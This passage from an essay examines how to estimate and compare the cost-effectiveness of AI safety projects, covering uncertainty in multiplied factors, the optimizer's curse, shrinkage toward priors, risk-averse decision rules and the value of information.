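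The formula seems to compare the benefit of ten years of spending with the consumption lost in only one. Counting all ten years changes the optimum as much as dividing the risk by ten would. The best share of GDP to spend at the baseline is then zero, and across Jones's ranges spending is worthwhile in roughly one run in six instead of two in three. Heavy spending would still be justified under less cautious assumptions. With an initial risk of 5%, the best share is 8.3%, the figure Jones gives for a 0.5% risk. In a survey that Jones cites, the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If the risk stays at 1% but one future generation is counted, the best share is about 5%.

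In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) reported Jones's result that optimal spending on reducing AI risk should be at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. That is true of about two-thirds of Jones's runs, and the article also mentions the third in which optimal spending is zero. But the claim holds only if the risk is higher than Jones's baseline or if people place some value on future generations.

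Jones also drew the inputs independently, so the simulations leave out any tendency for more dangerous AI to be harder to make safe. Such a tendency would reduce the benefit of spending.

### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Models of field-building (work to bring more people into AI safety research) have a longer chain of factors. An early example is the Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023). The centre, a nonprofit, had run a prize competition, a social event and a workshop for machine-learning researchers, and it measured their benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One is a year's work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them).

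The research that one participant produces is

type of researcher × ability × sum over 60 years of (time worked × relevance of the topic × productivity × discount for later work × chance of still being in the field)

The benefit of a programme is this total with the programme minus the total without it. The centre added the factors in stages, and the table gives the research years per $1 million after each stage.

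| Factors included | Trojan Detection Challenge (prize) | NeurIPS social | NeurIPS workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 1,800 | 34,000 | 3,100 |
| Type of researcher | 690 | 77,000 | 6,500 |
| Ability and relevance of the topic | 5,500 | 394,000 | 47,000 |
| Productivity, leaving the field and discounting | 390 | 29,000 | 3,300 |

NeurIPS is a large machine-learning conference. The second stage helps the social and the workshop because they attract professors, who each count as ten scientists in the model. It hurts the prize because the prize attracts many engineers, who each count as a tenth of a scientist.

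The last stage cuts all three results by a factor of about 14, mainly because the centre assumed that research loses 20% of its value for each year of delay. Someone who rejects that discount rate would get very different totals but the same ranking, because an error in a factor that multiplies every option equally cancels when a funder compares them.

Errors in estimates of relevance may not cancel out. The centre believed that, before the prize, the average scientist, professor or PhD student who entered worked on topics 5.05 times as relevant as adversarial robustness, and that the prize raised this to 5.15. Nearly all the long-term benefit comes from that small difference, which the centre estimated from the beliefs of people who ran such programmes. It conceded that this was not a robust method for such an important number. The results could differ by a factor of more than 1,000 between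 two plausible views about relevance.

The model uses distributions for uncertain quantities such as working hours and the number of participants, but its headline results are expected values. To test those results, the centre also varied some of the less contentious inputs, such as labour costs and the mix of participants, one at a time. The social, the most cost-effective programme by the headline estimate, was also the most fragile. Its budget was only $5,200, about half of it fixed costs, so a rise in labour costs could leave no money for attendees and reduce the benefit to zero. The figure of 29,000 does not show that possibility. Changing one input at a time cannot show what happens if several are wrong together.

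The chain also ends with an estimate of research years. To convert that to microdooms, a funder would have to multiply by the risk reduction per research year, which is at least as uncertain as any factor in the table.

### Distributions for the risk itself

Two further projects put distributions on the probability of catastrophe. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, from 2023, describes an interactive model of Carlsmith's six premises, built in the modelling software Analytica. The model uses the answers of researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's report. For each premise, it fits a bell curve to the logarithm of the odds, centred on the reviewers' median and with a spread set by their disagreement. It then draws a probability for each premise independently.

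The reviewers' own answers gave a median risk of 9.15%. In the simulation, the median was about 1%, and the risk exceeded 15% in about 10% of draws. The project's write-up interprets the simulated median as a 50% chance that an expert would put the risk below 1%, which is hard to reconcile with the reviewers' median. Independent draws combine different reviewers' doubts, as Froolow's synthetic estimates did, and produce low totals that few reviewers would have endorsed.

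The model also shows the effect of uncertainty more directly than Froolow's survey could. A user can start from Carlsmith's point estimates and gradually widen the distribution around each one. The median risk then falls from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean falls only slightly. The mean falls because the model fixes each input's median, and widening this kind of distribution pulls its mean towards 50%, which lowers the means of inputs with medians above 50%. Fixing the means instead would keep the mean risk constant.

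The write-up recommends using the mean of the distribution to make decisions. The spread still indicates how far someone's estimate might move in response to new evidence. Users can also give some weight to arguments outside the chain, such as comparisons with earlier technologies, in case the six premises leave out something important.

A 2026 project from AI Safety Camp, a programme in which volunteers do research together, replaces the chain with a tree. Herrington, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, describes a website that splits the future into exclusive branches. The first split is between worlds where AI makes a catastrophe more likely and worlds where it does not:

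P(catastrophe) = P(A) × P(catastrophe in A) + P(not A) × P(catastrophe in not A)

Here A stands for the worlds where AI adds to the danger. These worlds divide further by whether one AI system or several cause most of the danger, whether a single dominant system has a model of the harm it is causing, and whether it expects that harm. Because the branches cover every possibility, adding a split does not in itself lower the total, whereas adding a step to a chain of multiplied factors often does.

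Users enter their own probabilities, and the website calculates the sensitivity of the total risk to each one as a derivative. Suppose someone gives scenario A an 80% probability, with a 10% risk in A and 1% elsewhere. The total risk is 8.2%. Raising the risk in A by one percentage point adds 0.8 points to the total, whereas raising the probability of A by one point adds 0.09, so the total is about nine times as sensitive to the risk in A.

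The derivative doesn't account for how unsure the user is. If the risk in A could plausibly range from 5% to 15%, the total could vary by 8 points. If the probability of A could range from 50% to 100%, the total could vary by 4.5 points. By this measure, the risk in A matters less than twice as much as the probability of A. The website has a separate tool that shows how much the uncertainty in the total would shrink if the user were more certain of one number.

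It can also compare two people's estimates. In Herrington's example, person A puts the risk in worlds with multiple AI systems at 10%, and person B puts it at 15%. Adopting B's figure would raise A's total risk estimate by 2.2 percentage points, which implies that A gives those worlds a 44% probability. Changing someone's mind about a scenario they consider unlikely would have little effect on their total, even if the disagreement is large.

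The website lets users enter ranges instead of single probabilities and combine them in two ways. The "worst case" setting uses the ends of every range at once. The "independent" setting treats the ends as the 10th and 90th percentiles, fits a beta distribution to each range and runs a Monte Carlo simulation. If two equally likely branches each have a risk of 5% to 15%, the worst case setting gives a total risk of 5% to 15%, and the independent setting gives roughly 6% to 13%. Herrington generally recommends the independent setting. The wider range is more accurate for someone whose doubts about both branches come from a single question, such as how hard it is to control advanced AI.

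Readers mostly objected to the choice of branches. One thought that it hardly mattered whether the AI has a model of the catastrophe, and that questions were missing about how quickly AI will advance and whether current alignment methods will keep working. Another said that their estimate depended mainly on whether governments agree to a strong ban. Herrington replied that a structure meant for everyone will contain parts that mean nothing to some people and are essential to others. Someone whose estimate depends on a ban has to include that belief in the probabilities for several branches, and the website's sensitivity analysis will then list those branches without showing that they matter because of the ban.

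## How can uncertain estimates be used to choose between projects?

Two people who disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe can still agree on which of two projects to fund. If both projects reduce the same risk, that probability is a factor in both estimates, so it cancels when they divide one estimate by the other.

### Factors that cancel

Suppose the invented six-factor project has a rival that studies the same kind of failure. The two projects share four factors: the probability of catastrophe, the share of it due to that failure, the chance that developers adopt a result, and the chance that nobody else would have found it in time. They differ in the chance that the research succeeds and in how much of the failure's risk it would remove. The ratio of A to B is therefore

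(A's chance of success × share of risk A removes) / (B's chance of success × share of risk B removes)

With the tenfold intervals used earlier, each factor has a sigma of 0.70. Four independent factors remain in the ratio, so its sigma is √4 × 0.70 = 1.4, and its 90% interval extends a factor of 10 either way from the median. Simulating the two projects separately, with fresh draws for all twelve factors, would give a sigma of 2.42 and an interval that extends a factor of 54 either way. If A's median is twice B's, the chance that A is better is 69% in the first calculation and 61% in the second. A simulation gives the first result if it draws the shared factors once per run and uses the same draws for both projects.

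A funder should compare the two projects' expected values rather than average the ratio of their values over the simulation runs. If projects A and B have identical distributions, the means of A/B and B/A can both be 2.7, which would make each project appear 2.7 times as good as the other.

The more two projects differ, the fewer factors cancel in the ratio of their estimates. Work on AI and work on engineered pandemics reduce different risks, so the two probabilities of catastrophe stay in the ratio, although the value of preventing an extinction still cancels. When AI work is compared with malaria nets, nothing cancels, and the result depends on the size of the future.

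Cancelling also fails if the shared factor is correlated with the factors that differ. In this invented case, control of AI systems is equally likely to be easy or hard:

| | Control is easy | Control is hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an AI catastrophe | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Share of the risk that A removes | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Share of the risk that B removes | 1% | 2% | 1.5% |
| **Microdooms averted by A** | **600** | **1,800** | **1,200** |
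| **Microdooms averted by B** | **200** | **3,600** | **1,900** |

Project B is better than project A because it works best in the world with the most risk to remove. A funder who cancelled the 10% from both estimates and compared only A's 2% with B's 1.5% would wrongly choose A.

### The optimizer's curse

A funder choosing from a long list of projects will usually pick the one with the highest estimate. That estimate is probably too high, even if the estimators were unbiased, because a project is more likely to top the list if its estimate happened to err upward. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. It closely resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the contractor who makes the lowest bid has often underestimated the cost.

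In Smith and Winkler's simplest example of the optimizer's curse, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the funder should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The curse weakens as the true values move apart, though less quickly than the paper first reported. Smith and Winkler corrected the original figures in 2007 because of a mistake in their simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, and the funder picks the best option 73% of the time.

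When estimates are products of uncertain factors, the project with the highest estimate is likely to be greatly overestimated. Suppose ten projects would all avert the same number of microdooms, and each estimate multiplies six factors with tenfold intervals, giving a sigma of 1.71. The highest estimate will typically be about 13 times too high. If the projects share four of the six factors, errors in those four move all ten estimates together and don't affect which one ranks highest, so the highest is typically only about 4 times too high.

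*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician who published similar work in 2007, stresses that the curse inflates the estimate of what the chosen project will achieve. The funder may still have chosen well, because the project with the highest estimate is the best bet if all the estimates are equally rough.

Picking the project with the highest estimate can be a mistake when some estimates are rougher than others. *The best cause will disappoint you*, a post by the blogger titotal, describes a simulation in which all the projects' true effects come from the same distribution, with a standard deviation of 100 lives. Half the projects are "grounded", with an error of 50 lives in their estimates, and half are "speculative", with an error of 200. A speculative project had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. A funder who ignored the speculative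 projects would have saved nearly twice as many lives as one who picked the highest estimate overall.

### Shrinking an estimate

The remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and move it towards the prior, which is the value one would have expected before seeing the estimate. The rougher the estimate, the further it moves. Smith and Winkler proposed such a correction, and it removed the bias in titotal's simulation. The simulation gave grounded estimates a weight of 0.8 and speculative ones 0.2, so a speculative project needed an estimate four times as high to rank equally.

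For products, the natural place to do this is on the logarithmic scale. Write τ (tau) for the log standard deviation of the true effects across projects and σ for that of the estimate's error. If both are lognormal, the weight on the estimate is

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

and a project whose estimate is k times the typical one should be believed to be kʷ times as good. Suppose the typical $1 million project averts 1 microdoom, and the invented project's estimate is 8. With τ = 1 and σ = 1.71, the weight is 0.25 and the shrunken estimate is about 1.7 microdooms.

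That figure is a median. The remaining uncertainty has a sigma of 0.86, so the mean is 2.5 microdooms, compared with 1.6 for a project the funder knows nothing about. A careful estimate of only 3 microdooms, with an error sigma of 0.5, shrinks to a median of 2.4 and a mean of 2.7, so it ranks above the rough estimate of 8 on both measures.

*Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), an essay by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues for adjusting uncertain estimates of charities' impact toward an average. It notes that most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5. The website BeerAdvocate makes a similar adjustment in its rankings by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star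 reviews then scores 3.97, and one with a hundred scores 4.88.

Karnofsky also applied the idea to extravagant claims. If the prior for an action's value has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 unit, and somebody claims a value of X with an error whose standard deviation is also X, the adjusted value is X / (X² + 1). A claim of 10 is adjusted to about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001. Above 1, the adjusted value falls as the claim grows.

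### The answer depends on the prior

The main difficulty is that nobody knows how much the true effects of AI safety projects vary, or what a typical one achieves. The invented estimate of 8 microdooms gives very different answers under different priors:

| Log standard deviation of true effects (τ) | Weight on the estimate | Shrunken estimate, if a typical project averts 1 microdoom |
|---|---|---|
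| 0.5 | 0.08 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 4.8 |

The result also depends on the centre of the prior. If a typical project averts 0.1 microdooms and τ is 1, the estimate of 8 shrinks to 0.3.

David Barry made the same point in a comment on Karnofsky's essay, using an estimate that a treatment saves a life for about $100. He assumed this figure described a charity in the top 5%. A typical charity would then save a life for $4,500 if the middle 95% of charities span four powers of ten in cost-effectiveness, but for $260 if they span only one. Barry thought the width of this range was the real disagreement between GiveWell, which would not recommend a charity based on the $100 estimate, and a rival organisation that took such estimates more seriously.

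Karnofsky accepted that a prior is hard to justify, and preferred to rely on openly stated intuition where the formulas are too rough. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, an online reply, argues that his examples depend on an extreme prior. If the prior is a bell curve over the effect itself, a value ten standard deviations above the mean has about 10⁻²² times the probability density of the mean. Under the same prior, it would have been almost impossible for vaccinations in poor countries to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich countries, yet they do.

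A prior on the logarithm discounts large claims far less. With τ = 1 and σ = 1.71, an estimate of 800 times the typical project shrinks to 5.5 times, which is still higher than the 1.7 times that an estimate of 8 times shrinks to. The reply also tries a Pareto prior in which the chance of saving at least 1,000 lives per $1 million is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of saving at least 100,000 is 1 in a million. The second benefit is 100 times as large and 1,000 times as rare, so evidence only ten times as strong would make up the difference.

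Karnofsky answered that all models are simplifications, and that nobody had proposed a better one with different implications. This seems too generous to his model, since a lognormal or Pareto prior is no harder to use. But even under a prior that allows for very large effects, such effects are rare, so a claim of one needs strong evidence, and a product of six guesses is weak evidence.

The reply also warns against counting the prior twice. If an estimator lowers a few factors because the total looked too good, and a funder then applies the formula, the estimate is shrunk twice and ends up too low. This is a serious risk with AI projects, because the factors are judgements and estimators rarely say what they adjusted. GiveWell, which has better data, makes specific adjustments instead of applying the formula. For example, it multiplies its estimate for deworming by 0.13 because the evidence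 may not replicate.

Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, extended the approach to several models of the same decision, weighting each model in proportion to one over the square of its standard deviation. Suppose one model values a grant at 1, with a standard deviation of 1, and another values it at 1,000, with a standard deviation of 1,000. The combined value is about 1.001, so the second model has hardly any influence.

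A commenter on titotal's post objected that averaging models and then maximising expected value doesn't have this property. If there is a 1% chance that the second model is right and a 99% chance that the first is, the grant is worth about 11. The earlier calculation is valid when the models are two measurements of one quantity, and the commenter's is valid when they are competing descriptions of the world, only one of which is true. People also disagreed about which approach suited Froolow's synthetic estimates, but the choice matters more here because the answers differ by a factor of 11.

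### When the mean rests on its tail

After shrinking an estimate, a funder still has to decide what to do with a mean that comes mostly from unlikely outcomes. Some people would accept the mean. Their best argument is that, as in the earlier long-shot example, a 0.4% chance of removing 2,000 microdooms lowers the chance of catastrophe by as much as removing 8 for certain.

The argument is sound if the 0.4% figure is sound, but such figures are often guesses. In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk about Rethink Priorities' research, Clatterbuck (2024) said that working on these estimates had made her more wary of them. She said that much of the value they calculated came from something like a one-in-a-million chance, and that she had no information about whether the chance was one in a million, one in 100,000 or one in a billion.

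When the calculation includes the size of the future, choosing projects by their mean estimate can also lead to fanaticism, the willingness to give up any certain benefit for a tiny chance of an astronomical one. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* gives the example of a stranger who claims magical powers and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow in exchange for your wallet. For any probability above zero that the stranger will deliver, some promised reward is large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile.

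A second option is to **cap or trim the extremes**. Capping an input is easy to defend when its highest values are impossible, such as a probability above 100%. Trimming outcomes is harder to defend. The best argument for it is that a model is least reliable in its tail, where nobody can check it against experience. But the answer then depends on where the trimming starts:

| Outcomes counted as zero | Tenfold intervals | Hundredfold intervals, uncapped |
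|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 2,900 |
| Top 0.1% | 32 | 1,050 |
| Top 1% | 25 | 390 |
| Top 5% | 16 | 110 |

The figures are the mean microdooms of the six-factor project, treating its guesses as medians. Trimming also gives odd results for a funder with many projects. Removing the top 1% of outcomes reduces the value of a project with a 0.4% chance of success to zero, but a funder who backed 1,000 independent projects of this kind would have a 98% chance of at least one success and would expect four on average.

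Other people **use the median**, which barely depends on the tail and becomes stable after a few thousand simulated draws. Karnofsky's 2014 model uses medians because its very fat-tailed distributions gave unrealistically high means. When all the projects have the same sigma, the median and the mean rank them in the same order. The median is unreliable when the distributions have different shapes. For example, a project with a 49% chance of averting 1,000 microdooms and a 51% chance of averting none has a median of zero, so it would rank below a project that is certain to avert one microdoom.

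The last option is to **adopt a risk-averse rule**. Rethink Priorities distinguishes three attitudes that people often confuse. Some people want above all to avoid the worst states of the world, some want to avoid spending money that achieves nothing or does harm, and some dislike bets whose probabilities they can't estimate with confidence. The best argument for these rules is that they account for things many people care about but expected value ignores, while still providing a formula that others can inspect. They also offer a way to avoid fanaticism.

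One family of rules, from the philosopher Lara Buchak, ranks the outcomes from worst to best and shrinks the probability of doing better than each one. With three outcomes, the score is

worst + r(chance of beating the worst) × (middle − worst) + r(chance of the best) × (best − middle)

where r(p) = p gives ordinary expected value and r(p) = p² is strongly risk-averse. The earlier project with a 0.6% chance of removing 2,000 microdooms and a 0.2% chance of adding 2,000 has an expected value of 8. Under r(p) = p², its score is

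−2,000 + 0.998² × 2,000 + 0.006² × 2,000 = −7.9

The rule roughly doubles the weight on the small chance of harm and reduces the weight on the small chance of benefit to almost zero. Under the much milder r(p) = p^1.1, the score is 2.8. The project can therefore look good or harmful depending on how risk-averse the funder chooses to be.

### Risk-averse rules applied to existential risk projects

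In 2023, Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities applied several such rules to twelve invented existential risk projects, each costing $100 million. She counted only benefits to people over the next 120 to 180 years, so the results don't depend on the future being enormous. The projects differ in the chance that they have any effect, the chance that the effect is good, and the amount of risk they remove. The table shows four of them, along with nets from the Against Malaria Foundation. The scores are roughly years of healthy life per $1,000. Duffy reported the risk-averse scores as rounded powers of ten.

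| Project | Chance of any effect | Chance that an effect is good | Expected value | Averse to making no difference or doing harm | Averse to expected harm and uncertain probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 7 | 90% | 90% | 844 | 100 | 630 |
| Scenario 9 | 20% | 55% | 806 | −500 | −400 |
| Scenario 5 | 90% | 55% | 200 | −40 | 40 |
| Scenario 4 | 90% | 90% | 188 | 32 | 130 |
| Malaria nets | – | – | 19 | 16 | 16 |

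Scenarios 7 and 9 have almost the same expected value, but a risk-averse funder would fund Scenario 7 and avoid Scenario 9. All seven projects with a 45% chance that any effect would be harmful had negative scores if the funder was even slightly averse to making no difference. The last column uses a more lenient rule that gives credit for lowering the probability of a catastrophe even if none would have happened. Under that rule, only the four projects that also had an 80% chance of no effect had negative scores.

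The results for people who want to avoid the worst outcomes are less clear. Duffy's summary and Clatterbuck's talk both say that this attitude strengthens the case for existential risk work relative to other causes. But in Duffy's table of scores, moderate aversion of this kind lowers Scenario 7 from about 40 times the value of malaria nets to about 6 times. The summary may be comparing this attitude with the other risk-averse rules, but the table doesn't support the claim that it favors existential risk work more than ordinary expected value does.

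The twelve projects are guesses about what money might achieve, and Duffy lists several assumptions behind them that favour existential risk work. For example, every project is beneficial in expectation, and a project that backfires never raises risk by more than it would have lowered it. The invented six-factor project achieves 8 microdooms for $1 million, which is 80 basis points per $1 billion. That would count as implausible on Duffy's scale, because she treats 50 to 150 basis points per $1 billion as outside the range that researchers in the field give.

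None of the risk-averse rules is a convincing replacement for expected value. The rule about making a difference has the same defect as trimming, because if a thousand funders each refused a long shot, they would together give up a near-certain success. Clatterbuck said she had become less inclined towards this rule since the research. The chance that a project raises risk instead of lowering it deserves the most care, because it was usually decisive in Duffy's results, but most estimates of AI work either omit it or use a single guess. Clatterbuck tentatively rated work on governance and evaluations as fairly safe under all three attitudes to risk, an AI pause as somewhat riskier, and building new kinds of AI agents as poor, but she warned that this part of her talk was speculative.

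### Which factor is worth studying?

A funder may be able to improve an estimate before deciding. For a product of independent factors, the squares of the sigmas add up, so each factor has a definite share of the total variance of the logarithm. Suppose five of the six factors have tenfold intervals and one, the chance that the research succeeds, has a hundredfold interval:

| | Share of the log variance | 90% interval of the product after learning it exactly |
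|---|---|---|
| Chance that the research succeeds | 44% | a factor of 13 either way |
| Any one of the other factors | 11% | a factor of 26 either way |

Before any further research, the overall interval runs from 1/32 of the central estimate to 32 times that estimate. Studying the factor with the widest interval is the best way to narrow the overall interval.

Narrowing the interval is useful only if it could change a decision. When two projects have a factor in common, learning its value cannot change which project is better, however uncertain it is. The funder should therefore look at how much each factor contributes to the variance of the ratio of the two projects' estimates. The probability of catastrophe, which people argue about most, often contributes nothing because it is the same for both projects. It becomes worth studying when the funder is deciding how much to spend on AI safety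 in total, or is comparing AI safety with other causes.

The value of information is the expected value of choosing after learning something, minus the expected value of choosing now. Suppose project A's chance of adoption is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, and A would avert 4 microdooms in expectation at 10% and 12 at 30%, for an average of 8. A funder choosing now would pick A over a rival that averts 5 for certain. A funder who first learned the chance of adoption would pick the rival at 10% and A at 30%, averting (5 + 12) / 2 = 8.5 on average. The information is therefore worth half a microdoom. If A costs $1 million, averting half a microdoom through A costs about $60,000, so the funder should pay at most that much for a study that reveals the chance of adoption.

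| What the rival averts | Choose now | Choose after learning the chance of adoption | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 microdooms | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 5 microdooms | 8 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 microdooms | 8 | 10 | 2 |

Research is worth the most when the options have similar estimated values. One of Karnofsky's complaints in 2011 was that people who maximise rough expected values have no reason to investigate them. Calculating the value of information partly answers this, because it gives a funder a reason to investigate, as long as the estimate accounts for the chance that it is wrong. Clatterbuck noted that someone who dislikes uncertain probabilities would pay more than the calculated value, because they value having clearer probabilities as well as making a better choice.

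Each factor's share of the variance is a rough guide to which factors to study. A factor that nobody can learn about is not worth studying, however wide its interval. The shares can also mislead when the mean comes mostly from the tail of the distribution, because the mean then depends mostly on the high ends of the factors' ranges.

### What an estimate should state

A reader can apply any of these methods only if the estimator supplies the right information. For the six-factor project, with the guesses as medians and tenfold intervals, four lines are enough:

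| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Which average | Mean of 35 microdooms; the median is 8 |
| 90% interval | 0.5 to 134 microdooms |
| Share of the mean from the tail | The top 5% of outcomes supply 53% |
| Correlations | None assumed; a correlation of 0.2 between the logarithms of every pair would raise the mean to 150 |

A reader who sees "8 microdooms" needs the first line to know whether to compare it with another project's mean or its median. They can use the interval to work out a sigma of about 1.7, then shrink the estimate using their own prior. A reader who distrusts extreme outcomes can see from the third line how much of the value they would lose by ignoring those outcomes. The fourth line shows how much the mean depends on treating the factors as independent.

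With little extra work, an estimator can list each factor separately with its interval, so that readers comparing two projects can cancel the factors they share. The estimator can also easily note any factor already lowered because the total looked too good, so that a funder doesn't shrink the same estimate again.
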